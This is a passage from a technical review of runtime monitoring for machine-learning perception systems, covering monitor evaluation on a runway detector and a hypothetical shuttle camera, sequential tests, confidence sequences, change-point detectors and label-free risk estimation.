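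The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small, fast model trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true rectangles was at least 70% of their combined area, a stricter threshold than the usual 50%. The domain monitor checked the six flight parameters, and a second monitor used brightness, saturation, entropy and edges to detect unfamiliar images. Images that passed both went to the detector, and a box monitor checked its output. The table gives the results for each monitor alone and for every combination. The last two columns are additional calculations from the paper's figures.

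| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| Declared-domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar-input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% | 19.9% |
| Model-error | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% | 18.1% |
| Domain + unfamiliar | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 21% | 19.5% |
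| Domain + model-error | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% | 17.6% |
| Unfamiliar + model-error | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 26% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half, from 0.202 to 0.105. Their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains, so Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other. They also say that the availability is still too low for a safety-critical system.

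The added columns give a less favourable picture. The three monitors together reject 0.097 + 0.311 = 40.8% of the images, and only about 24% of the rejected images were errors. Among the images they accept, the error rate falls only from 20.2 to about 17.7%. Most of the reduction in hazard comes from using the detector less often. Rejecting 40.8% of the images at random would have left a hazard of

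0.202 × (1 − 0.408) ≈ 0.120

The monitors therefore account for the difference between 0.120 and 0.105. Switching the system off 40% of the time would produce the rest of the improvement without monitors.

The model-error monitor did best by this standard, since 38% of the images it rejected were model errors, almost twice the base rate. Adding the unfamiliar-input monitor to the other two rejected a further 13.1% of the images, of which about 18% were model errors. The error rate was the same among all the images the other two accepted, so on this test set the additional rejections were no better than random.

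Some of the domain monitor's availability cost should not count against it. The test set included images from outside the declared domain, and the availability cost includes every correct detection that the monitor rejected there. The makers never claimed that the detector would work in those conditions, so the declaration requires the monitor to reject its detections there.

The second experiment is more favourable to unfamiliar-input monitoring. Dario and colleagues altered the same test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity, without changing the flight data. The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give the share of images each monitor rejected, which is the sum of its safety gain and availability cost.

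| Test images | Errors without a monitor | Rejected by unfamiliar-input monitor | Rejected by model-error monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20.2% | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| Thick fog | 29.3% | 94.7% | 17.0% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 15.3% |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 100% | 13.2% |

Strong Gaussian noise, a random speckle over the whole image, made the detector wrong four times out of five. The model-error monitor missed 94% of these errors. Dario and colleagues suggest that such monitors are sensitive to whatever disturbs the model they depend on. The unfamiliar-input monitor rejected every image, which is the right response to a broken camera and the best practical argument for having this kind of monitor.

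In its other results, however, the monitor's rejection rate tracked the change in the four image properties, which was a poor guide to how much the detector's performance suffered. Under mild Gaussian noise, the monitor rejected 99.8% of the images, although the detector was still right about 68% of them. Under the medium frosted-glass blur, the detector's error rate was almost twice that on unaltered images, but the monitor rejected hardly any more images.

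Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable because such corruptions are rare. That is reasonable for an aircraft that can break off its approach on the few occasions when the camera fails, but not for a shuttle in a city where the same haze returns every November. The declared domain as written requires clear weather, so the fog images fall outside it. On those images, the unfamiliar-input monitor was in effect substituting for a missing weather sensor.

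### Testing a monitor on harmful and benign shifts

The runway results suggest testing a monitor on two kinds of shift inside the declared domain, those that break the safety requirement and those that do not. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise defines a harmful shift by an excessive loss of performance, whatever the inputs look like. The shuttle's makers could begin with five tests, using the miss rates they already know:

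| Test | Clear day, rain, low sun | Lens | Risk | Should the alarm sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80, 15, 5% | Old | 0.29% | No |
| Wet season | 60, 35, 5% | Old | 0.35% | No |
| Winter | 60, 25, 15% | Old | 0.61% | Yes |
| New lens | 80, 15, 5% | New | 0.59% | Yes |
| New lens, little low sun | 83, 15, 2% | New | 0.32% | No |

The share of pedestrians on clear days falls by 20 points in both the wet season and the winter, so a monitor that measures only how much the mix has changed gives the same reading for both. If it raises an alarm in winter, it will also raise one in the wet season, when the shuttle is still well within its 0.5% limit. The two lens tests separate a change in the images from a change in risk. A monitor that reacts to scattered light may raise an alarm in both tests, while one that checks declared conditions won't respond to either.

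The makers can build the first three tests by drawing encounters from their labelled recordings in the stated proportions. They should draw whole encounters, because shuffling single images would break up the runs of misses that cause collisions. The lens tests need new recordings, or at least a physical imitation such as the tape in the German flight test, because a real lens may scatter light in ways that software blurring does not reproduce.

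*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests monitors by swapping in a different data set, and acknowledges the drawback that two data sets can differ in several ways at once. If a monitor trained on one city's streets raises an alarm in another city, the test can't show whether the light, the camera or the architecture caused it. The study also compares monitors that judge single images with monitors that collect a batch first. Batch monitors can detect shift effectively, but they take longer because they need to gather enough images. For the shuttle's winter, the monitor needs a batch because a single image can't show a change in frequency.

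The makers should report the safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost separately for each of the five tests, since an average would hide the failure of a monitor that raises alarms in the wet season but not in winter. These measures do not depend on how the monitor works. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), for example, applies them to a monitor made of fuzzy rules, which allow a condition to be partly true. The makers should also report what rejecting the same share of images at random would achieve, because a monitor that does barely better gets most of its benefit from using the system less.

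Developers have to set a monitor's threshold on one set of recordings and test it on another, because they don't know the best threshold in advance. Guérin and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison of six monitors by giving every monitor that needed a threshold the best one for the task, since choosing thresholds was not their subject. They add that a result holds only for one model in one domain, so developers have to repeat the tests whenever they retrain the detector.

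Finally, the tests have to include the rest of the shuttle. A rejected image may make no difference if the radar has already stopped the shuttle, and a correct alarm may come too late for the shuttle to stop. Ferreira and colleagues describe studies that run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous events it prevented and its unnecessary interventions. Replaying a winter afternoon and a rainy one this way would show the makers how many collisions the monitor prevents on the first and how many needless stops it causes on the second.

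## Setting the alarm at the point where the requirement is broken

Suppose the operator's staff check each month's recordings and count how many pedestrians within 30 metres the camera missed. In a month with 10,000 pedestrians, the 0.5% limit allows 50 misses. By chance, a shuttle that keeps to the limit will sometimes miss 55 people, and one that breaks it will sometimes miss only 45, so the staff need a rule for when the counts justify an alarm.

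### Three rules for raising the alarm

They could choose any of these:

- The **difference rule** raises an alarm when the data look different from earlier data.
- The **violation rule** raises an alarm when the evidence shows that the risk exceeds the limit.
- The **assurance rule** raises an alarm when the evidence no longer shows that the risk is within the limit.

The difference rule allows false alarms from benign shifts, such as the shuttle's wet season. It can also miss harmful shifts. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) showed this in simulations with a classifier whose accuracy depended on how common each of two classes was. The simulations used a test that checks whether a stream of cases still looks like random draws from a single distribution. In the original data, 25% of cases belonged to one class. When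 that share was 75% from the first day of service, the test could not detect the shift, because the new cases all resembled one another. When 100 ordinary cases came first, the test detected the jump in only a small fraction of 50 runs, although accuracy had dropped by more than 10 percentage points. The test also reacted similarly to a slow benign drift and a slow harmful one.

The violation rule lets the shuttle run until there is enough evidence that its miss rate is over the limit, while the assurance rule lets it run only while there is enough evidence that the rate is within the limit. With 10,000 pedestrians and 95% confidence, 63 or more misses show that the shuttle is over the limit, and 38 or fewer show that it is within it. Any count from 39 to 62 shows neither, so only the assurance rule raises an alarm. The table shows how often each rule would raise an alarm after one month's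 count.

| Conditions | True risk | Violation rule | Assurance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | 0.29% | Almost never | 4% |
| Wet season | 0.35% | Almost never | 27% |
| Fourth month of gradual drift | 0.41% | Almost never | 62% |
| Winter | 0.61% | 42% | Over 99% |

The violation rule can miss a real violation, and in winter it would do so more often than not. The assurance rule can raise an alarm when the shuttle is still safe. If a missed violation can kill someone and the fallback is safe, the assurance rule is the better choice. The violation rule suits cases where errors do little harm or where stopping is dangerous. An operator can also use both, for example by restricting the service when assurance lapses and suspending it when the staff can show a violation.

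Under the assurance rule, a camera that only just meets its requirement, with a true risk of 0.41%, would set off the alarm in most months, so the makers have to build one well inside the limit. The rule also raises an alarm if the staff stop checking recordings, which is reasonable because nobody would then know the miss rate.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, point out that evidence that a system keeps its limit would stay valid indefinitely if the distribution never changed, but under distribution shift it applies only to the period that supplied the data. The staff therefore need fresh counts, and even a good count describes the streets as they were last month. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) addresses the similar question of whether the evidence about a deployed system is still sufficient,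 and notes that researchers had not yet applied the statistics of continuous monitoring to it.

### Why repeating an ordinary test inflates false alarms

The table covers a single month, but a monitor runs for years. An ordinary test with 95% confidence allows a 5% chance of a false alarm each time the staff use it. If they test a fresh month's data twelve times a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

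1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Adding each month's data to the earlier data and testing the total slows the increase in the false-alarm rate but does not stop it. In 1974 the statistician Klim McPherson calculated that ten looks at accumulating data in a medical trial raise a 5% false-alarm rate to nearly 20% (James Lind Library, *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*). To bring it back to 5%, each look must use a threshold of 1.07%. With no limit on the number of looks, the false-alarm rate can reach 100% (*Always Valid Inference*, 2015). The average of a growing sample approaches the true value, but if the staff keep testing long enough, it will at some point differ from that value by more than any fixed number of standard errors.

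Repeated looks affect the assurance rule differently. A shuttle over the limit has to pass every month to stay in service, so each look is another chance to catch it. But a safe shuttle with a risk of 0.29% has about a 42% chance of at least one needless alarm in a year.

One remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm probability among the looks. *Steady Continuous Monitoring is (Just Barely) Impossible for Tests of Unbounded Length* (2024) explains that if each of *d* looks has a false-alarm probability of α, the total can reach *d*α, so the shares must add up to the intended total. If the monitor has no end date, the shares must keep shrinking. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried giving half the total to the first look, a quarter to the second, and so on, but the shares shrank so fast that the resulting interval did not narrow as data accumulated. Shares inversely proportional to the square of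 the look's number worked better but still wasted much of the evidence, because this kind of correction ignores how much successive looks have in common.

A better remedy is a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. An ordinary lower bound *L* on the risk *R* is correct with probability 1 − δ at one sample size chosen in advance. A lower confidence sequence satisfies

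P(*L*ₜ ≤ *R* for every *t*) ≥ 1 − δ

where *t* is the number of cases so far. The staff can look after every pedestrian, stop whenever they like, and still have at most a δ chance of ever seeing a bound that is too high.

These bounds have to be wider than ordinary ones. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) shows that their width cannot shrink faster than √(log log *t* / *t*), while an ordinary interval shrinks as 1/√*t*. The difference is small in practice. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) constructs a bound that stays less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval while the sample grows 100,000-fold.

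### A test for a harmful increase in risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas used confidence sequences to build a test that follows the violation rule. It needs the correct answers for the cases it counts, although these may arrive late or in batches. The steps are:

1. **Choose the error to count.** Its value must have a known upper and lower limit. For the shuttle, a missed pedestrian counts as 1 and a detected one as 0.
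2. **State the hypotheses.** Let *R*ₛ be the risk under the original conditions, *R*ₜ the risk in service, and ε the increase that the makers will tolerate. The null hypothesis, which the test assumes until the evidence contradicts it, is *R*ₜ ≤ *R*ₛ + ε. The alternative is *R*ₜ > *R*ₛ + ε.
3. **Find an upper bound *U* on the original risk.** The makers calculate it once, from labelled cases that they kept out of training. An ordinary bound is enough because the sample is fixed. It may be too low with probability at most δₛ.
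4. **Find a lower bound *L* on the risk in service.** The staff update it as new cases arrive, so it must be valid at every moment. The probability that it is ever too high is at most δₜ.
5. **Raise an alarm when *L* > *U* + ε.**

If the shift is benign, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δₛ + δₜ. A false alarm means that *L* exceeds *U* + ε even though *R*ₜ does not exceed *R*ₛ + ε. That can happen only if *L* is above the true risk in service *R*ₜ or *U* is below the true original risk *R*ₛ. The probability that at least one of these bounds is wrong is at most δₛ + δₜ. To limit the probability of a false alarm to 5%, the makers could set δₛ and δₜ to 2.5% each.

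Suppose the makers' upper bound *U* is 0.35% and they tolerate an increase of 0.15 percentage points. The alarm then sounds when the lower bound on the risk in service passes 0.5%. This version has a drawback for safety, because a poor camera or a small test sample raises *U* and so permits more misses in service.

The absolute version avoids this problem by replacing *U* + ε with a fixed limit, so the alarm sounds when *L* > 0.5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of warning when accuracy drops below 80%, instead of when it drops 5% below its original level. The absolute version suits a limit that comes from a hazard analysis. It also leaves the whole 5% error probability for the lower bound, since the original risk no longer has to be estimated. Because it uses misses in service, it can detect sampling bias.

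Timans and colleagues test an absolute limit by betting against it. The test starts with a wealth of 1. Each case multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(*z* − 0.005)

where *z* is 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, and λ is the stake. With a stake of 0.2, each miss multiplies the wealth by 1.199 and each detection by 0.999. If the risk is exactly 0.5%, the average multiplier is 1, so the bets make no profit on average. Their wealth then has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm at 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm probability below 5%, however long the monitor runs. If the risk has been 0.61% from the start, the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 27,000 pedestrians, or just under three months. The stake may change from one case to the next, as long as the test sets it before it knows the outcome.

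The false-alarm guarantee needs no assumption about the kind of shift. But it limits only false alarms, so an operator can't treat the absence of an alarm as proof that the shuttle is within its limit. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas to models that keep adapting in service.

### What the experiments found

Podkopaev and Ramdas first tested their method on simulated data, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. They used 1,000 labelled cases to estimate the original risk, and the upper bound was about 2.5 points above that estimate. To trigger an alarm, the lower bound on the risk in service therefore had to rise about 7.5 points above the estimate. They varied how common one class was, drew up to 2,000 cases from each new mix and repeated the process 250 times. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the errors detected more of the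 harmful shifts than bounds that do not, and detected them sooner.

In another simulation, the share of one class rose from 25% to 85% in steps of 10 percentage points, one step every 200 cases. Some confidence sequences are valid only if the risk stays constant, so the researchers used one from Howard and colleagues that remains valid when the risk drifts. The test consistently detected the harmful increase.

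They then used two sets of images that other researchers had altered to make recognition harder:

| | Handwritten digits | Photographs of animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Error counted | Wrong digit | Correct label missing from the model's list of candidates |
| Increase tolerated | 10 points | 5 points |
| Alterations tested | Blur, displacement, a zigzag line | Three levels of fog |
| Alterations that consistently caused an alarm | Displacement | Thickest fog |

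The test raised no alarm on unaltered digits. Displacing a digit reduced the network's accuracy the most, although it arguably looks like the mildest change to a human. Five separately trained networks gave the same result. An engineer judging the images by eye would probably have worried about the zigzags instead.

These results show that the method can separate harmful from benign shifts when the change in risk is large. But a tolerance of 5 or 10 percentage points is far too coarse for a camera whose limit is 0.5%.

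### The cost of measuring rare errors

In winter, the shuttle's risk is only 0.11 percentage points above its limit. Suppose the staff want a bound within 0.1 points of the measured miss rate, with 95% confidence on the side that matters. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of limited quantities, requires

*n* = ln(1/δ) / (2*w*²) = ln(20) / (2 × 0.001²) ≈ 1.5 million labelled cases

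where *w* is the permitted error. At 10,000 pedestrians a month, the shuttle fleet would need about twelve and a half years.

Hoeffding's inequality demands so many because it allows for the worst possible variance, that of a coin toss, which is 0.25. An error with a probability of 0.5% has a variance of 0.005 × 0.995 = 0.004975, about fifty times smaller. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance σ² into account:

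*n* = 2 ln(1/δ) × (σ² + *w*/3) / *w*² ≈ 32,000 labelled cases

That takes a little over three months. A team that applies a textbook bound without considering the variance could conclude that it cannot monitor a rare error, when it needs only a fiftieth of the data that the bound implies.

Both figures assume that the staff look only once, at a sample size they chose in advance. Bounds that are valid at every moment need more cases. An ordinary interval based on the normal approximation would need about 13,500. Halving an interval's width takes four times as many cases, so bounds up to twice as wide would need up to about 54,000 for the same precision, which is more than five months of service. Rare errors may require even more, because Howard and colleagues made their comparison with evenly balanced outcomes.

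The betting test needed only 27,000 pedestrians because its stake suited a risk of 0.61%, which the staff would not know in advance. If they chose a stake suited to a much larger increase in risk, the bets could lose money in winter even though the shuttle was over its limit.

### The weakness of averaging over all past service

When conditions drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the running risk, which is the average risk over every case since monitoring began. A long period of good service can then hide a later violation. Suppose the shuttle runs for 12 months at 0.29% and then jumps to 0.61%. After *n* more months, the running risk is

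(12 × 0.29% + *n* × 0.61%) / (12 + *n*)

This does not pass 0.5% until *n* reaches about 23. By then the shuttle has been over its limit for almost two years and has missed about 250 more pedestrians than the limit allows. After three years of good service, the same jump would go undetected for almost six years. These figures assume that the staff know the true risk, and a lower confidence bound would take longer to pass the limit.

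Timans and colleagues therefore test the stricter hypothesis that the risk is within the limit at every moment. This keeps their false-alarm guarantee but does not by itself make the alarm fast. By their analysis, the worst-case delay grows with the length of good service before the change. With a fixed stake of 0.2, for example, the wealth from the bets would fall almost to zero during the shuttle's first 12 months, and would then need about 53 months at 0.61% to recover and reach 20.

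In their experiments, the researchers prevented these losses by setting the stake to zero whenever the average miss rate was below the limit. But if that average covered all past cases, the shuttle's stake would stay at zero until the average passed 0.5%, again after about 23 months. They reduced the delay by using a sliding window that drops older cases. A shorter window reacts faster but raises the chance of a false alarm, because it contains fewer cases.

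They tested the method on image streams with a 10% limit on errors and a 10% limit on the probability of a false alarm. In one stream, the share of images unlike the training data rose by 5 points every 200 steps. An alarm based on the plain running average, with no allowance for chance, followed the true risk well but gave too many false alarms. The betting test kept to its false-alarm limit but had longer delays. In another stream, from satellite images taken over several years, the error rate dipped slightly in the second year and then rose sharply, which is a hard case for an average over all past data. The betting test again had the shortest delays among the methods that controlled false alarms.

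### Detecting a change-point

A change-point is the unknown moment when the risk first exceeds the limit. The staff can start a new test every month, rather than rely on one test that has run since the first day, and raise an alarm when any of the tests detects a violation. One of these tests will begin close to the change-point and use little data from the earlier period when the risk was within the limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe this as a way to turn their test into a change-point detector.

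Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give a more efficient method that combines the tests into one number. Let *L*ₙ be the factor by which month *n* multiplies a bet against the limit. The Shiryaev–Roberts version adds up the wealth of the bets started in every month so far:

*M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1)

The 1 is the stake money for the month's new bet. The CUSUM version keeps only the most successful bet:

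*M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × max(*M*ₙ₋₁, 1)

Both start at zero. The table shows their values for the shuttle, calculated with the stake of 0.2 and the expected number of misses in each month.

| Month | Misses | *L*ₙ | Shiryaev–Roberts | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 29 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| 13 | 61 | 3.09 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 14 | 61 | 3.09 | 12.7 | 9.5 |
| 15 | 61 | 3.09 | 42 | 29 |
| 16 | 61 | 3.09 | 133 | 91 |
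| 17 | 61 | 3.09 | 416 | 280 |

With a threshold of 120, the Shiryaev–Roberts version raises an alarm four months after the jump, CUSUM after five, and the running average after 23. The twelve good months hardly delay the first two alarms, because those methods start a new bet each month with fresh money.

The threshold also determines how often false alarms occur. Shin and colleagues prove that with a threshold of *A*, the expected time to a false alarm (the average run length) is at least *A* steps. With monthly updates, a threshold of 120 means an average of at least ten years. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) shows that, for its own detector, the probability of a false alarm within *m* steps is at most *m*/*A*. For a threshold of 120, that would be at most 10% in the first year. These figures hold even if the risk is exactly at the limit,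 and false alarms would be far rarer at a risk of 0.29%.

A higher threshold lengthens the detection delay. The table shows the limit on the average delay after the jump to 0.61%, calculated with Shin and colleagues' formula. This limit assumes that the jump comes at the start of a month and that misses occur independently.

| Average time to a false alarm, at least | Threshold | Average detection delay, at most |
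|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 4.8 months |
| 10 years | 120 | 6.8 months |
| 100 years | 1,200 | 8.9 months |

Each tenfold reduction in the false alarm rate adds about two months to the detection delay. The delay depends much more on the size of the violation. If the risk jumps to 1.51%, as it would with the new lens in winter, the same monitor will usually raise an alarm at the first monthly update, even with the highest threshold.

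The staff do not know the size of the next jump, so they do not know the best stake. Shin and colleagues solve this by averaging several detectors with different stakes, which preserves the guarantee. They demonstrated the method on the points difference in Cleveland Cavaliers basketball games. The team improved sharply after LeBron James returned in 2014. They looked for a change from an average below −1 to an average above 1, with at least 1,000 games expected before a false alarm. The detector raised its alarm during James's first season back.

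An average run length is a weaker guarantee than the one Podkopaev and Ramdas give for their original test, which has a high probability of never giving a false alarm. A change-point detector can keep the stronger guarantee if later bets start with less money, so that all the starting amounts add up to no more than 1, but it then takes longer to detect later changes. For example, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, start the bet at step *j* with 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)). For the shuttle, a bet that starts in month 13 then needs 182 times as much growth to reach the same threshold, which takes about 4.6 more months at the winter risk. After ten years of service, the extra delay is about 8.5 months. For a service with no end date, an occasional false alarm is usually better than these longer delays.

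### Separate limits for each condition

If the makers have set separate limits for clear days, rain and low sun, the staff need a detector for each. But three tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, can together have up to a 15% chance of at least one. Timans and colleagues warn that their method's guarantee covers one test over time but not several tests together.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For change-point detectors, this means multiplying the threshold by that number. If three detectors each use a threshold of 360 instead of 120, the average time to the first false alarm from any of them is at least ten years. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that this holds even if the conditions are not independent, provided each detector remains valid when the staff also use information from the others.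 This matters for the shuttle because a dirty lens could affect the camera in all three conditions.

A less strict correction lowers the threshold when several detectors have high values. With *K* conditions and a single-detector threshold of *A*, it reports *r* conditions if the *r* highest detector values all reach *KA*/*r*. For the shuttle, one detector must reach 360, two must both reach 180, or three must all reach 120. This correction finds a widespread problem sooner, but it controls the share of reports that are false, not the number of false reports. An operator who would restrict the service only in the reported conditions may accept one false report among several true ones. If any report would stop the whole fleet, the Bonferroni correction is more suitable.

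No correction can keep that share low in every report if the detectors are bound to give a false alarm eventually. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show why with a case in which nothing has changed. If the staff wait for the first alarm, every condition reported is a false alarm, however long they waited. The researchers therefore measure errors relative to the expected monitoring time. A stricter alternative is to raise the threshold over time. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a survey, explains that if the change comes late, the threshold is already high and the delay in detecting it can be long.

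The correction adds little delay, because delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. Tripling the threshold adds about a month to the detection of the shuttle's winter jump. Dividing the data adds more. With the original mix, only 500 pedestrians a month appear in low sun, where the camera misses 3% against a limit of 1.8%. With a suitable stake, a detector for that condition would typically need about three and a half months to reach a threshold of 360. That is still useful, because it would find the weakness before winter, while the total risk was 0.29%. A detector for a group that makes up 0.1% of pedestrians, with the same miss rate and limit, would need more than 14 years.

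## Monitoring when correct answers are late or missing

Every detector so far counts misses, so the shuttle's staff would have to review recordings of 10,000 encounters a month to find the pedestrians the camera missed. Other operators have to wait for correct answers. If a hospital model predicts which patients will die within 14 days, nobody can score a prediction until those days have passed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research papers and practitioners' writing, finds that teams mostly track performance by comparing predictions with labels (recorded correct answers). Without labels, they use the model's own uncertainty, a second model, or a model trained to predict errors.

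### What the inputs cannot reveal

Removing a pedestrian light, as in the earlier example of concept shift, changes how many people step into the road but not what people at the kerb look like. A monitor that receives only images and predictions gets the same data before and after the removal, so it cannot detect the change, whatever method it uses.

Monitors that use only a model's inputs can miss a change in the relation between inputs and correct answers. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* demonstrates this with fraud records. The test relabelled fraud as legitimate until the observed fraud rate fell from 3.6% to 0.2%, without changing the inputs. The label-free monitor raised no alarm in any of five periods. In a similar test in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), the indicators did not change at all, because they were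 calculated from the same inputs. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that, for models that rank company shares, no combination of input-based scores can detect a change better than chance if only the relation between input and answer changes.

The problem remains even when the inputs do change. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that knowing the whole training distribution and the exact distribution of new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on those inputs, unless an assumption about the shift fixes p(y | x), the probability of each answer given the input.

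An invented example shows why. A simple detector reports a person whenever an image contains an upright shape. Before release, 200 of every 1,000 images contain an upright shape, and in service 500 do. The increase may come from more people, who look the same as before (label shift), or from more upright shapes of every sort, each as likely to be a person as before (covariate shift).

| Per 1,000 images | Before release | More people | More upright shapes of every sort |
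|---|---|---|---|
| Upright shape, person | 160 | 480 | 400 |
| Upright shape, no person | 40 | 20 | 100 |
| No upright shape, person (missed) | 40 | 120 | 25 |
| No upright shape, no person | 760 | 380 | 475 |

The monitor counts 500 upright shapes in both cases, but the detector misses 120 people in one and 25 in the other. Any method that estimates the number of missed people from this count alone must be wrong in at least one case.

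Every label-free estimate therefore depends on an assumption. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) lists some common ones, such as that the engineer knows how often each answer occurs, or that the model's confidence is calibrated, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Garg and colleagues set a confidence threshold on labelled test data so that the share of cases below it equals the error rate. They then use the share of cases below the same threshold in service as the estimated error rate. In their experiments, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, but it assumes that the share below the threshold still equals the error rate in service, and they acknowledge that the method must fail under some shifts.

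### Combining a few true labels with many machine-made ones

An operator who can obtain some labels needs much weaker assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, by Guangyi Zhang and colleagues, uses an automatic judge, a second model that guesses the correct answers, and corrects its bias with a small labelled sample. The estimated risk is

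R̂ = η · *J*ᵤ + (*T* − η · *J*ₗ)

Here *J*ᵤ is the error rate according to the judge on the unlabelled cases, *J*ₗ is the same rate on the labelled cases, and *T* is the true error rate on the labelled cases. The factor η sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

If both samples are random draws from the same current cases, *J*ᵤ and *J*ₗ have the same expected value, so the two terms with η cancel on average and leave the true risk, however bad the judge is. A poor judge does make the estimate less precise, so the method reduces η when the judge has been unhelpful. It must choose η from earlier data only, or the estimate could become biased.

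Suppose the shuttle has the new lens in winter, when the camera misses 9% of people in low sun. In one month, the fleet meets 1,500 people in low sun. At the depot, a larger network processes the recordings, including later images in which each person is closer, and marks the encounters where the camera appears to have missed someone. Staff check 300 of the encounters, chosen at random.

| | Encounters | Misses according to the judge | Misses according to staff |
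|---|---|---|---|
| Not checked by staff | 1,200 | 60 (5%) | – |
| Checked by staff | 300 | 18 (6%) | 33 (11%) |

With η = 1, the estimate is

5% + (11% − 6%) = 10%

The judge alone would have given about 5%, barely half the true rate, and the staff's labels alone would have given 11%. The combined estimate is closer because the judge found more misses in the checked sample than elsewhere, which suggests the sample happened to contain more difficult encounters. If all the judge's marks were correct, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, versus 1.8 for the staff's labels alone. Without the judge, the staff would have needed about 500 labels to reach the same precision.

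The labels have to be recent, because a new lens can change how often the judge is wrong, and they have to include enough errors. At a miss rate of 0.5%, the fleet's overall limit, 300 labels would contain only one or two misses. If the judge overlooked half of all misses, the standard error of the estimated miss rate would be about 0.3 points, more than half the limit.

Zhang and colleagues decide when to raise an alarm by putting their estimate into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, which otherwise needs every case to be labelled. The test's false-alarm guarantee still holds, whatever the judge's quality or the kind of shift. Their main experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step and made the task harder over time. The first added noise to images, and the second gave a small language model questions it could not answer.

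| | Risk passes the limit | Alarm with labels only | Alarm with labels and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Step 600 | About step 800 | About step 760 |
| Language model | Step 280 | About step 530 | About step 500 |

The judge shortened the delay by a fifth in the first experiment and by an eighth in the second. A monitor with no labels gave no alarm in the image test. Better judges led to earlier alarms. The average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest of five language models as judge and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Current models should do better.

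In separate trials without a harmful increase in risk, the language-model monitor's false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target. But the researchers' default setting allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, five times what the shuttle's makers would accept, and a stricter setting would lengthen the delays.

### Predicting the model's errors

When an operator has no labels from service, it can train a second model on older labelled data to predict the first model's errors. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) argue that predicting errors can be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of case that the first model handles badly.

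Their estimators were still poor, explaining only 10 to 26% of the variation in errors in the main tests. The monitor therefore doesn't rely on the predicted values themselves. It uses labelled data from before release to choose two thresholds, one for what counts as a large error and one for the predicted error that flags a case. It tries many pairs and rejects those where too many of the flagged cases had small errors. From the rest, it keeps the pair that catches the most large errors. In service it uses the inequality

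share of large errors ≥ share of flagged cases − share of wrongly flagged cases

The monitor can count flagged cases, but it cannot identify the wrong flags without labels. It therefore estimates the share of large errors using the share of wrong flags from before release, which assumes that wrong flags have not become more common. It raises an alarm if this estimate is clearly higher than the share of large errors before release.

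A benign shift can break this assumption. Suppose an estimator flagged 5% of cases before release, 4% correctly and 1% wrongly, and flags 9% in service. The formula then puts the share of large errors at 8% or more. If the extra flags all come from wet streets whose reflections look difficult but don't cause large errors, the true share is still 4% and the alarm is false.

Amoukou and colleagues created more than 7,000 shifts in four data sets by leaving most cases of one kind out of the training data, then including them in the deployment data. The monitor detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The numbers of harmful and benign shifts suggest that roughly 7% of benign shifts caused an alarm. A simpler monitor that averaged the predicted errors detected 67% of harmful shifts, and 41% of its alarms were false.

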